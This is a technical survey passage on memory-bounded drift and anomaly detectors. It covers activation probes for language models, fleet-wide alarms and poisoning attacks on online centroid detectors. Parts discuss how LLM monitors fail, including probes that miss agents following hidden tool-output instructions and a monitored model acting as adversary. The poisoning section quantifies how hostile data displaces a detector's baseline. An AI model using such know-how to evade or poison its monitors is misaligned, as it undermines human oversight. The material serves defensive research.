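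*An Efficient Variant of One-Class SVM with Lifelong Online Learning Guarantees* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2025) describes another detector of fixed size. The detector turns each observation into a fixed number of random sine and cosine features, which approximate a kernel, and flags the observation if a weighted sum of these features falls below a threshold. It learns the weights and the threshold in one pass over the data. It is intended to detect outliers in network traffic from smart devices, rather than a small shift of the mean.

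### Unsupervised detectors on text and dialogue

An unsupervised detector receives examples of normal behaviour but none of the failure. The clearest test on real text comes from Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*. Their gambler tries to learn the direction of the change during monitoring. The main version works on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and repeats four steps:

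1. It finds the point in the past stream that best separates earlier from later embeddings.
2. It trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart.
3. It bets that the classifier will score the next text higher than it scores 30 normal calibration texts on average.
4. It adds the winnings to an e-detector.

The gambler never sees the calibration texts or her returns, so she cannot learn the calibration sample's random errors and bet on them. Shaer and colleagues dealt with the same problem by charging for every bet. Zhou and colleagues prove control of the average run length (ARL) only in the limit of a large calibration set, and they assume independent observations. In their simulations, 30 calibration texts were enough.

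One experiment replayed clinical notes that an AI scribe had drafted at a San Francisco hospital system, together with the doctors' edits, from 60 days before and after a known model update. The adaptive detectors flagged the update much faster than detectors with a fixed direction. A variant in which a language model proposes yes-or-no questions about the texts was slower here but more informative. It showed that doctors had to restructure notes or delete irrelevant content less often after the update, so the alarm signalled an improvement.

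When restaurant reviews began to mention ambiance more often, a fixed detector was slow to detect the change, even though its direction was built from sentences about ambiance. Detecting a change within 36 observations, as in the earlier example, requires the right direction in the model's activation space, and a description of the failure in words may not supply it.

The published gambler refits on the entire past stream, so its memory use has no fixed limit. With 100 notes a day and an embedding of 4,096 numbers for each note, it would grow by about 600 MB a year.

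Detectors do worse on dialogue. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested them on conversations whose quality deteriorates. In one experiment, no configuration caught more than 6.7% of the changes at a false-alarm level of 5%, which is hardly better than chance. In another, rules tuned on GPT-4o-mini were applied unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on Llama and 1 of 18 on Gemma. A threshold on a label-free score caught 11 and 16, respectively, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable dialogues.

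### Probes for known failures

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. Engineers train it on labelled examples of the failure they want to catch. The simplest kind stores one weight per activation, which takes 16 kB in this example. Training supplies the direction that an unsupervised detector lacks, but the probe may miss a failure that its training examples did not include.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now running in the public versions of Gemini. The experiments used probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as a language model used as a judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8% of prompts with uncertain probe scores to such a judge reduced the errors further, though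 the error bars are wide.

The main difficulty was itself a distribution shift, because probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. If 50 harmful tokens score 4 each and all others score −1, the average is 1.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but −0.98 in one of 10,000. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the highest score instead of the average. A one-pass detector can do this by storing one number for each of the probe's outputs, so these probes fit in bounded memory. However, they classify individual prompts and do not test whether the stream has changed. Gemini also runs on Google's servers.

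Some other methods use directions that represent known character traits. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises several that track how far a model moves along such directions during fine-tuning. One of them, by Nghiem and colleagues, distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly, including on three kinds of data that were new to it. It detected drift at about the time the model's answers became measurably worse, so it gave little advance warning. For a device whose weights should never change, a 32-byte checksum would reveal any change, but not whether it is harmful.

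A probe with a high AUROC can still make a poor alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) examined probes on four benchmarks. One probe for recognising high-stakes inputs had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of them at a false-alarm limit of 5%. In another test, a probe predicted whether an AI agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool output it had read. The AUROC was 0.922, but at the 5% limit the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once in ten attempts. The main probes also had false-alarm rates of 19% to 20% at thresholds meant to allow 10%.

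Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Ten independent checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have a 40% chance of raising at least one. Setting the threshold also takes data. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of normal cases will raise an alarm, an engineer needs at least 59 independent normal cases. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the engineer needs about 30,000.

Gao also points out that all the information in the activations is already in the text and settings that produced them. A monitor with unlimited computing power could therefore do equally well from the full input. The advantage of activations is that the model has already computed them.

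| Study | Detector reads | Examples of the failure | False alarms | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Embeddings or answers to questions | None | ARL near or above the target | Grows with the stream |
| *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* | Scores of dialogue turns | Rules tuned on another model | 25% to 50% of stable dialogues for the threshold rule | Not given |
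| Gao | Activations | Labelled | 19% to 20% at a limit of 10% on one benchmark | Fixed once trained |
| Kramár and colleagues | Activations | Labelled | Part of a weighted error rate | Fixed once trained |

None of these studies tests an unsupervised drift detector with strictly bounded memory on a deployed language model. The Gemini probes come closest in memory use and deployment, and the scribe experiment comes closest in purpose.

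### Defining normal behaviour

A language model's inputs vary from day to day with what its users want, whereas the apple camera always photographs apples. Yao Xie lists other sources of change in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026): users adapt to earlier answers, search results and tools change, and providers update the model. The observations are therefore neither independent nor exchangeable, and most guarantees for unsupervised detectors require one or the other.

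Suppose one direction in the activations separates programming questions, which average +1, from requests for letters, which average −1. If the share of programming questions falls from 60% to 40%, the mean moves from 0.2 to −0.2. That shift of 0.4 is almost as large as the shift of 0.5 in the earlier calculation, so a sensitive detector would raise an alarm over a harmless change.

A separate baseline for each topic would remove this effect. The means for 100 topics take up only 1.6 MB, but the engineer would need 2,200 reference prompts per topic, or 220,000 in total. Collecting them at 100 a day would take six years, and people would start asking about new topics in the meantime.

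Sometimes a detector has no stable period to learn from. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* examined dialogues in which quality declined from the first turn, so the reference data already contained the problem the detector was supposed to find.

Xie recommends reducing each interaction to a score, such as a measure of reliability or safety, and running a change detector on that score. The monitor can then use CUSUM or another one-dimensional method, and it needs to store only a few numbers. Xie acknowledges that no single score suits every purpose. For example, a monitor that tracks only the share of requests the model refuses would not detect that the model had started inventing medical references if it still refused as often as before.

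A single score can miss a shift in the activations. If the score is a projection onto one direction, a shift of 0.5 in a random direction typically moves the average score by only 0.5/64, or about 0.008. Detecting that change at three standard deviations would take about 147,000 prompts, or four years at 100 a day. A shift exactly perpendicular to the chosen direction does not change the average score at all.

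## A fleet of devices that sends alarms instead of logs

The monitors described so far compare a device only with its own past. If the entropy of an apple camera's output rises, the lens may have clouded, a new variety of apple may have reached every camera in the company, or the scores may have been high by chance. The scores can be the same in all three cases when the alarm goes off, so no algorithm on that camera can tell them apart. Alarms from other cameras can help, and they use far less bandwidth than logs.

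### False alarms across 10,000 devices

Suppose a company runs 10,000 devices that each make 1,000 predictions a day, and each monitor has an average run length (ARL) of one million predictions. A single device then raises a false alarm about once every 1,000 days, but the whole fleet raises about 10 a day.

If each device also develops a real fault once every ten years, the fleet has 2.7 real faults a day, and nearly 80% of its alarms are false. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) uses the term "false discovery rate" for the expected share of detections that are false. It warns that a detector that works well on one stream may work badly when used unchanged on many.

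A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms. With an ARL of 100 million, the fleet would raise one false alarm every ten days, and only about 4% of its alarms would be false. CUSUM's delay would grow by only a third, which is less than a day for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations. However, the ARL is hard to check on a single device, which would need 274 years to make 100 million predictions. The fleet makes that many in ten days, so the company can check the threshold only by counting alarms across the fleet.

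The count also helps to separate chance from a change that affects many devices. If the monitors err independently, the number of false alarms per day varies around 10 with a standard deviation of 3.2, and reaches 20 about once in 290 days. Sixty alarms in one day would need another explanation. Counting alarms within smaller groups can reveal more. A hundred devices with the same software version produce one false alarm every ten days on average, so three in one day are suspicious. In a fleet with 100 such groups, though, chance alone produces three in one day in some group about every 65 days.

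These calculations require similar false-alarm rates on all devices, but some devices have noisier data than others. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026) has each device set its own error threshold at the median of its past errors plus 1.48 times their typical distance from that median. If errors are normally distributed, this threshold is one standard deviation above average, so 16% of errors exceed it even when nothing is wrong. The device therefore raises an alarm only if the errors stay high.

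### LE3D's vote and its comparison of neighbours

Mavromatis, Sanchez-Mompo and colleagues (2022), in *LE3D*, describe a system for cheap temperature, humidity and pressure sensors. Small computers near the sensors run three detectors on each stream of readings:

- ADWIN compares the older and newer parts of its compressed window.
- The Page-Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, adds up how far the readings lie from their running average.
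- KSWIN compares the distributions of recent and earlier readings in a window of fixed size.

The three detectors rarely flag the same reading, so LE3D collects their flags over a window and declares drift if at least two detectors have flagged something. The window is short after a sharp change in the average and longer after a small one. If each detector raised a false flag in 10% of windows, independently of the others, two or more would do so in 2.8% of windows. The real benefit is probably smaller, because all three use the same data and the same odd readings can trigger false flags in more than one detector.

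In the second tier, each computer sends its neighbours the result of the vote, the result of a statistical test on the recent readings, the type of sensor, and details such as the room number. The test subtracts each sensor's own starting average, so a thermometer that has always read half a degree too high doesn't stand out. LE3D labels the drift natural if similar sensors drift together, but if one sensor drifts alone, it labels the drift abnormal and reports it for inspection.

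Comparing devices shows whether a change is shared, which is only a clue to whether it is harmful. When the heating comes on in an office with eight thermometers, all eight readings rise and the drift counts as natural. If one thermometer's electronics fail, its drift counts as abnormal, but so does the drift of a working thermometer beside an open window. Drift caused by a faulty software update that reaches all eight devices would count as natural, as would drift from eight lenses of the same age clouding at the same rate.

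LE3D's main accuracy figure is an F1 score of up to 97%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The figure covers only the first tier. Mavromatis and colleagues generated streams of 40 segments, based on a week of readings from eight devices in a university office. The first segment was normal, and each later one was equally likely to be normal, to drift gradually or to jump. For the smaller drifts, F1 was lower but stayed above 83%.

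Only about 35% of the segments in this test were normal, so a detector that always raised an alarm would reach an F1 of about 79%. The published figures may not be F1 scores, however. A competing method that reported "normal" throughout scored about 32%, but its F1 would be zero. Its score is close to the share of normal segments, so the published figures may be closer to plain accuracy, on which the constant alarm would score 65%. Mavromatis and colleagues report no accuracy for the second tier, the part that a single device cannot replace.

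The false-alarm rate is also unknown. LE3D adjusts its detectors until they raise no flags on the first 100 readings, but 100 readings without a flag can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 in 50. At that rate, a thousand sensors that report every ten seconds would produce 8.6 million readings and about 170,000 false alarms a day.

On a Raspberry Pi with 1 GB of memory, each reading takes 150 to 600 microseconds to process. At one reading per second, the whole system, including its messaging software, uses only 0.45% of the processor and 7.8% of the memory. The program keeps old readings, so its memory use grows until someone limits it.

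Raw readings can stay on the local computer, although Mavromatis and Khan's *Demo* (2022), a companion paper, describes an option to forward them to a server. Even without the raw readings, an alarm that reports a temperature change and a room number may show when people are in the room.

### One bit at a time

A server that receives only alarms needs a rule for combining them. The simplest is to act on the first one. In *One shot schemes for decentralized quickest change detection*, Hadjiliadis and Zhang (2008) proved that, in the limit of very rare false alarms, this rule performs as well as collecting all the data if the change reaches the sensors at different times. The proof assumes independent observations.

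When a change reaches every sensor at once, acting on the first alarm wastes most of the evidence. Suppose 40 apple cameras each take one image per second, and a new variety of apple shifts all their scores by 0.1 standard deviations. With an ARL of one million seconds for the whole system, a server that receives every score would detect the shift after about 70 seconds. If each camera ran its own CUSUM instead, the first alarm would come after roughly 1,700 seconds.

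Fellouris and Moustakides (2012), in *Bandwidth and Energy Efficient Decentralized Sequential Change Detection*, recover most of this loss with one-bit messages:

1. Each camera adds up its log-likelihood ratios, the increments that CUSUM uses.
2. When the total reaches an upper or lower limit, such as 0.5 or −0.5, the camera sends one bit to say which, and starts again from zero.
3. The server converts each bit back into evidence and adds it to its own CUSUM.

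With these limits, each camera sends one bit about every 25 seconds, and the server detects the shift after about 80 seconds. One camera's bits for a day fill 440 bytes, though the address information on each message would take much more. Fellouris and Moustakides prove that the extra delay, compared with sending the full data, stays bounded no matter how rare false alarms have to be.

The proof holds only if the sensors are independent and the distributions before and after the change are known. Forty cameras under the same flickering lamps are not independent, so the flicker could look like overwhelming evidence of a change. To find a single clouded lens, the server must also keep a separate sum for each camera, but this takes only 40 numbers.

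### Summaries that a server can merge

Two summaries are mergeable if the server can combine them into the summary that one device would have computed from both streams. Counts, sums, histograms with the same bins and many randomised sketches are mergeable, but medians are not.

If each of the 10,000 devices sends a daily confidence histogram of 80 bytes, the server receives 800 kB a day. By merging the histograms, the server can detect very small changes that the devices share. A shift of 0.01 standard deviations reaches three standard errors after 90,000 scores. One device takes 90 days to produce that many, but the fleet takes 13 minutes, so the server could detect the shift that quickly if the devices reported often enough. *Leveraging Optimal Transport for Distributed Two-Sample Testing* (2025) also pools statistical distances from separate devices, without their data, to find shifts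 that are too subtle for one device to detect.

Merged data are slow to reveal a fault in a single device. If one device's scores shift by a full standard deviation, the fleet's average moves by 0.0001 standard deviations, and the shift takes 90 days to detect in the merged data. A CUSUM on that device, designed for a shift of this size, would detect it after about 28 predictions. A fleet therefore needs both local alarms and merged summaries.

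Merging can also protect privacy. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Meta in which phones answer statistical queries. Each phone computes its answer locally, encrypts it and sends it to a secure area of a server's processor. The phone first checks that the secure area is running the published program. That program adds up the answers, drops groups with too few phones, adds random noise and releases only the totals. Users must still trust the processor's manufacturer.

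These protections hide the information an engineer would need to find one faulty phone. But a query can still group the answers by software version or city, which is enough to locate many shared causes.

*DriftGuard* (2026) gives up some of this privacy to decide which devices should retrain together. Each device sends its average accuracy and a summary of its activations, and the server groups devices with similar summaries. Each device needs local labels to measure its accuracy.

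### Sending only the questionable inputs

An alarm or a histogram can't show whether the model's answers are wrong. In *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications*, Davalas, Michail and colleagues (2026) therefore have a human expert label some of the inputs. The device stores inputs on which the model has low confidence, or on which the model and its user repeatedly disagree. It uploads them when the storage is full or the disagreement persists. After the expert labels them, the server retrains the model on a mixture of new and old examples and sends it back to the device.

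The table gives the model's average accuracy on new data, which Davalas and colleagues measured with three simulated users per task.

| Task | Before retraining | Random inputs sent | Low-confidence inputs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 71.3% | 74.4% | 78.6% |
| Objects on the road | 69.8% | 74.8% | 75.5% |
| Malaria in blood cells | 90.3% | 95.4% | 94.6% |
| Diseased leaves | 78.7% | 89.7% | 91.5% |

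Most of the gain comes from simply having new labels. Choosing low-confidence inputs helped clearly with traffic signs and slightly with road objects and leaves, but did not help with blood cells. The confidence measure requires backpropagation, so it can't be used with some compressed models.

Unlike the other designs, this one can reveal a change in how apples should be graded. If the buyer starts accepting light bruises, an expert who knows the new rule will label the uploaded images accordingly. However, the expert never sees apples that the model misgraded with high confidence, so the device should also upload a few random images.

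Labelling is likely to cost more than bandwidth. If the fleet uploads 1% of its inputs, experts receive 100,000 images a day. Labelling them at five seconds per image takes 139 hours. Davalas and colleagues do not measure the bandwidth, and they note that storing samples may require the user's permission. The inputs that confuse a model may also be the most private ones, such as an unusual medical image.

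*Online Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in IoT under Data Distribution Shifts* (Marinova, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) has the server detect the drift as well. The device uploads at least 15 of every 64 images, starting with those most likely to be anomalies, and the server tests whether they differ from the previous batch. In one experiment with artificially corrupted photographs, the server detected 39 of 54 shifts and raised 35 false alarms in the other 701 batches.

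That is a false-alarm rate of 5%, the level Marinova and colleagues chose for the test. This rate is tolerable for one device, but 10,000 devices would cause 500 unnecessary model updates per round. The design assumes that the device lacks the memory to detect a shift itself, although a CUSUM over the anomaly scores would store only one number.

### Nazar's log of flags

*Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023) introduced the phone monitor mentioned at the beginning. After every prediction, the phone checks whether the model's confidence is below 0.9. It sends the result to the cloud, even when there is no alarm, along with the device number, location, time and model version. It also uploads 1% of its inputs by default.

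A single flag is weak evidence. On an equal mixture of clean and altered images, the detector's F1 score was 0.73, while flagging every image would give 0.67. Nazar therefore looks for circumstances in which flags are unusually common. Hao and colleagues illustrate this with five predictions from two phones:

| City | Weather | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | Clear | No |
| New York | Clear | No |
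| New York | Clear | Yes |
| New York | Snow | Yes |
| Helsinki | Snow | Yes |

Both predictions in snow have flags, compared with one of the three in clear weather, so the flag rate is three times as high in snow. New York also looks suspicious, with flags on two of its three predictions. Nazar then treats the flags in snow as explained and checks New York again. Only one of New York's three predictions now has a flag, which is below the required 51%, so Nazar drops New York and keeps snow.

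The same analysis can single out one phone, because the log also includes the device number. In a test with eight combinations of rain, snow and fog, it grouped the images perfectly in seven. The test was easier than a real investigation because Hao and colleagues added the weather effects to the images according to weather records that were also in the log. If the true cause were a lens from one manufacturer, and the log did not include the lens maker, Nazar could identify the phone model or the city as the cause instead.

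A log of flags also contains the time and place of every prediction, so someone with the log can trace a user's movements even without the uploaded images. Hao and colleagues leave stronger privacy protection to future work.

The designs would produce very different amounts of traffic for a device that makes 1,000 predictions a day on uncompressed images of 150 kB each. The figure for Nazar assumes 50 bytes per log entry.

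| System | Sent per device and day | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Mavromatis and colleagues | Votes, test results and sensor details | Prototype with emulated drift |
| Marinova and colleagues | At least 35 MB | One simulated device |
| Davalas and colleagues | 150 kB per questionable image | Simulated users |
| Hao and colleagues | About 1.6 MB | Cloud prototype with emulated phones |
| Srinivas and colleagues | Encrypted answers to queries | Production system, tested on nearly 100 million Android phones |

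Only Meta's system has run on a large fleet, and it collects statistics rather than drift alarms. Its results show that phones can deliver private summaries at this scale, but they don't show how many false alarms a fleet of drift detectors would raise.

### Devices that send nothing

If devices send only alarms, the server can't distinguish a healthy model from a crashed monitor, because it receives nothing in either case. Some rules for combining alarms make this worse. Fellouris and Moustakides discuss one that raises an alarm only when the CUSUMs of all sensors are above their thresholds at the same time, so a single dead sensor would block the alarm permanently.

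Stored messages can also mislead. LE3D's messaging server keeps each detector's latest decision and sends it to any program that connects later. If a computer fails just after reporting "no drift", the server still sends that report, and without a time stamp it looks current.

The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a short message sent at regular intervals to confirm that the device is working. If 10,000 devices each send 20 bytes of heartbeats a day, the total is 200 kB a day. The 40 cameras in the one-bit scheme need no separate heartbeat. Each camera normally sends a bit about every 25 seconds, so ten minutes of silence almost certainly means a fault.

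Silence is harder to interpret on phones, because people switch them off or take them out of range. If each phone in a fleet of 10,000 has a 5% chance of failing to report on any given day, independent of other days, about 500 are silent each day, but only about one is silent for three given days in a row. Real absences last longer, since a phone may spend a month in a drawer. In Meta's system, phones report only when they are idle and have resources to spare, so a missing report is weak evidence of a fault.

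The server also needs to know how many monitors are running, because thirty alarms from 10,000 monitors is a lower rate than thirty from 3,000. *Mayfly* (2024), which describes another system for private statistics from phones, measures what share of the devices with an active feature contribute to a query. It gets the total number of those devices from ordinary usage reports, which they send separately.

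A device can keep sending a "running" heartbeat after its detector has stopped. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a production system that trains models on phones and collects more detailed health reports, which include memory use, errors and software versions. Engineers could use these reports to distinguish a phone that had trained a model but failed to upload it from one that had failed just after loading the model.

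A useful heartbeat from a drift monitor would contain the number of predictions since the last report, the highest value the running sum reached, and the result of a self-test. In the self-test, the device would feed a stored series of scores from hazy images to a copy of the detector and check that the copy raises an alarm. The prediction count would reveal a monitor that no longer receives scores, and the self-test would reveal one that receives them but can't raise an alarm.

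## A detector whose picture of normal is shifted by hostile data

A detector that keeps updating its baseline learns from the inputs it accepts, so anyone who supplies some of those inputs can influence what it accepts later. Security researchers call this poisoning. In the apple plant, the attacker could be a grower who profits if odd-looking fruit stops setting off the alarm. Unlike a clouding lens, which also shifts the baseline, the grower can choose fruit whose images shift it most.

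In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) calculated how much hostile data it takes to move a very simple baseline. They assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm, its training data and its current state, but can only add new data. Assuming the attacker knows this much is standard in security, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once an attacker learns the secret.

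### How far one input can move the centre

The detector stores a centre *c*, the average of normal observations, and a radius *r*. It flags any observation further than *r* from the centre and uses the others to update the centre. The radius stays fixed, because an attacker could also manipulate a learned radius. Kloft and Laskov measure the damage by the displacement D, the distance the centre has moved in the attacker's direction, divided by *r*. An observation 6 radii from the original centre in that direction becomes acceptable when D reaches 5.

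Suppose first that the detector never forgets. Its centre is the plain average of *n* clean observations and everything it has accepted since. An accepted observation lies at most *r* from the centre, so the *i*-th hostile one can move the centre by at most *r*/(*n* + *i*). Adding up these steps gives

D ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*).

The attacker therefore needs at least *n*(e^D − 1) hostile observations. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph had already found this exponential growth in 2006.

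Now suppose the detector has a fixed effective memory of *n* observations and updates its centre by the rule *c* ← *c* + (*x* − *c*)/*n*. The running average of confidence scores from the apple camera works this way, with *n* = 100. Each accepted observation can move the centre by *r*/*n*, no matter how many came before it. After *i* hostile observations, D can reach *i*/*n*, so *n*D hostile observations are enough to reach a given D.

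For *n* = 1,000 and D = 5, the detector that never forgets withstands about 147,000 hostile observations, while the one with a fixed memory withstands only 5,000. At one image per second, that is 41 hours compared with 83 minutes.

Forgetting is useful when the data genuinely change. If a new harvest moves the average within the radius, the detector with the fixed memory covers 90% of the distance in 2,300 images. The one that never forgets needs 9,000 images if it has already seen 1,000, and nine million, or 104 days' worth, if it has seen a million. Both use about the same storage, since a plain average needs only the centre and a count, so the trade-off between adapting to genuine changes and resisting hostile ones depends on how long old data keep their influence.

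### Four ways to forget

Kloft and Laskov consider four rules for removing an old observation when a new one arrives. The detector can drop the oldest observation, a random one or the one nearest to the new observation. It can also subtract the current average, the fixed-memory rule described above. Only this last rule avoids storing all *n* observations. The table gives the number of hostile observations needed for a large and a small displacement when *n* = 1,000.

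| What the detector removes | What it stores | D = 5 | D = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Centre and count | 147,000 | 197 |
| The current average | Centre | 5,000 | 180 |
| A random observation | 1,000 observations | 5,000 on average | 180 on average |
| The oldest observation | 1,000 observations | about 2,700 | 166 |
| The nearest observation | 1,000 observations | depends on the number of features | depends on the number of features |

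The result for random removal follows from the one for the current average, because a randomly chosen observation equals the average in expectation.

Removing the oldest observation gives less protection than the paper suggests. In the 2010 version, Kloft and Laskov call this rule "essentially equivalent" to subtracting the average, and neither version has a separate theorem for it. The centre's displacement does grow linearly in the long run, but about twice as fast as when the average is subtracted. At first the detector discards clean observations near the original centre, which would have held the centre back more than the current average does. Working through the update rule gives about 2,700 hostile observations for D = 5.

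Kloft and Laskov could not derive a formula for the rule that removes the nearest observation, so they simulated it with 100 stored observations. The displacement again grew linearly. It stayed comparable to that of the detector that never forgets when there were only a few features, but with many features the rule was less secure than subtracting the average, even though preserving variety among the stored data sounds safer.

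The last column of the table shows that the exponential advantage almost disappears for small displacements. A detector that never forgets is then protected mainly by its long history. After a million clean observations, an attacker would need 197,000 hostile ones to move its centre by 0.18 radii.

### When most of the data are honest

So far, every new observation has been hostile. Let ν now be the hostile share of the stream, and let the honest observations average out at the original centre. In a detector with a fixed memory, hostile observations push the centre outwards by at most ν/*n* radii per observation on average. Honest ones pull it back by (1 − ν)D/*n*, which grows as the centre moves away. The two forces balance at

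D = ν / (1 − ν).

Kloft and Laskov prove that the average displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. The limit is 0.053 radii for a hostile share of 5%, 0.25 for 20% and 1 for 50%. An attack fails on average if its target lies further than this outside the original boundary. (The paper prints this condition with the inequality reversed, but its formulas are correct.)

The size of the memory, *n*, affects how fast the centre approaches the limit and how much it fluctuates, but not the limit itself. With ν = 5% and *n* = 1,000, the centre covers 90% of the distance in about 2,400 observations. The proof gives an upper bound of 0.024 radii on the standard deviation of the long-run fluctuations, which is nearly half the limit. A detector with a short memory may therefore occasionally accept something beyond the limit by chance. With *n* = 100,000, the standard deviation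 is at most 0.0024 radii.

Kloft and Laskov consider this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential one for a detector that never forgets. The comparison is uneven, because the exponential result allows the attacker to control the whole stream. If the hostile share is 5% for both detectors, they have the same limit of 0.053, but the one that never forgets is still more resistant, taking about 10,300 observations to cover 90% of the distance.

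Drift in the honest data adds to the displacement when it is in the attacker's direction. If haze moves the average of the honest data by 0.1 radii, a 5% share of hostile data can bring the total displacement to 0.153 radii.

The bound is least helpful for a monitor that sees only one source of data. On a busy website, an attacker's data is mixed with that of thousands of ordinary visitors, but a phone may have only one user, who controls all its inputs. Pooling the baselines of 40 devices would reduce one hostile device's share to 2.5%, but the devices would have to send out their averages. If the monitored model is itself the adversary, it might influence every activation the monitor reads, and the bound would then offer no protection.

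### A cap on false alarms

The bound also assumes that the detector accepts every honest observation. But as the centre moves, some honest observations on the far side fall outside the radius. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back, and the displacement speeds up.

Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to cap the false-alarm rate, the share of honest observations that the detector rejects. If this rate exceeds α, the detector returns to a saved safe state. The average displacement is then at most

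(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)),

provided that the honest data are symmetric around the original centre in the attacker's direction. For a hostile share of 5%, a cap of 0.5% gives a limit of 0.058 radii, only slightly more than the 0.053 without rejected honest data. A cap of 10% would give 0.170.

Applying the cap requires knowing which of the rejected observations were honest. In their experiments, Kloft and Laskov measured the false-alarm rate on 500 honest web requests that they had set aside. The apple camera could store a fixed reference sample and regularly check what share of it the current centre would reject. With 128 four-byte features per image, 500 reference images take up 256 kB, almost the entire memory of the Raspberry Pi Pico. A sample of 100 takes up 51 kB but can measure the rate only in steps of 1%.

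Counting all rejected inputs would save this memory, but then a batch of bruised or unusual apples could trigger a reset. Someone could also send junk to stop the detector from adapting. Kloft and Laskov mention attacks that cause false alarms but leave them out of their analysis.

### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They sampled 2,950 of them as normal data and used 69 instances of 20 known exploits as hostile data. The detector counted how often each sequence of three bytes occurred in a request.

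In the first experiment, the attacker controlled the whole stream. The detector stored 250 requests and always removed the one nearest to the new request. To make the detector accept an exploit, the attacker had to send between 2% and 35% as many hostile requests as were stored, or at most 88. The centre moved about half as fast as the formula for subtracting the average predicts, partly because real requests cannot take every mathematically possible form.

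The other experiments limited the attacker's share of the traffic. With a centre computed from 1,000 requests, the exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary. According to the formula, an attacker would need to supply 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic to shift the centre that far. Kloft and Laskov then simulated attacks for the closest and the furthest exploit against a detector that subtracts the average.

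| Exploit | Distance outside the boundary | Predicted hostile share | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 0.058 radii | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| Furthest | 0.179 radii | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The predictions are very accurate, at least for these two exploits. A 15% share would be expensive to buy on a popular website but easy to reach on one with little traffic.

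Kloft and Laskov also measured how much false alarms rose during simulated attacks of 10,000 steps, and concluded that capping the false alarm rate at 0.5% would not disrupt normal operation. This figure is imprecise because 0.5% of the 500 requests they set aside is only two or three requests.

The experiments do not test how well the protected detector adapts. Kloft and Laskov drew the honest requests repeatedly from one fixed set, so the honest traffic never drifted. A frozen detector would have done just as well on these data.

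### Protecting the baseline

New data cannot shift a frozen baseline, so freezing also protects the betting tests that rank new scores against a fixed reference sample. However, the reference data have to be clean, and they go out of date. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in network attack detection as permanent and partly adversarial, and notes that it affects both the attacks and the normal background. A frozen baseline would therefore go out of date quickly in that setting.

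A device can also keep a frozen centre next to an updated one and raise an alarm if they are too far apart. The Keio detector compares two centroids in this way, though its default threshold is loose. With 128 features, the two centres take up only 1 kB. If the alarm level is 0.1 radii, hostile data cannot move the updated centre further than that without setting off the alarm, whatever its share of the data. A new harvest may also set off the alarm, so a person has to decide whether hostile data caused the change.

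Slower updates also delay the attacker. If the detector has an effective memory of a million images, an attacker who controls the whole stream needs 180,000 images, or 50 hours, to move the centre by 0.18 radii. The detector then takes 27 days to absorb 90% of a legitimate change, which may be acceptable for harvests but not for a new lamp. If the attacker controls only part of the stream, slower updates give the technician more time but do not reduce the maximum distance the attacker can move the centre.

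A median could replace the average, since extreme values affect it less. For a single normally distributed score, if 5% of the data is hostile, the median of a long window moves by at most 0.07 standard deviations. The centre of Kloft and Laskov's detector could move by 0.17 if its radius allows one false alarm in 1,000. Most of this advantage disappears in high dimensions, because the small shifts in the separate medians add up. With 128 independent features, the medians together can move by 0.75 and the centre by 0.71. Exact medians also require storing the window, and 1,000 observations would not fit on the Pico.

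Robust averages are also common in federated learning, in which several sites train a shared model and send a server only their model updates. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in water plants, found that these averages offer no protection against corrupted training data, because an update can look normal even when the data behind it are false. The proposed system therefore also checks each batch of data before a plant trains on it.

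Kloft and Laskov suggest a similar delay for a single detector. It could hold new data for a period such as 24 hours, estimate the false-alarm rate, and only then update the centre. A day of the apple camera's activations would take up 44 MB. The Pico could instead average the day's accepted images into a 512-byte candidate centre and test that on its reference sample. Waiting does not by itself prevent gradual displacement of the centre, so the protection depends on how good the test is.

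Admission filters such as MemStream's threshold do not prevent gradual displacement either. Gabriela Cretu and colleagues proposed filtering new data with several small models built from different parts of the past data. Kloft and Laskov object that this fails against an attacker who knows those models. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports that existing defences for models that predict numbers also failed when the hostile data were designed to be hard to detect. A new cleaning method called BayesClean did better.

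### Baselines inside neural networks

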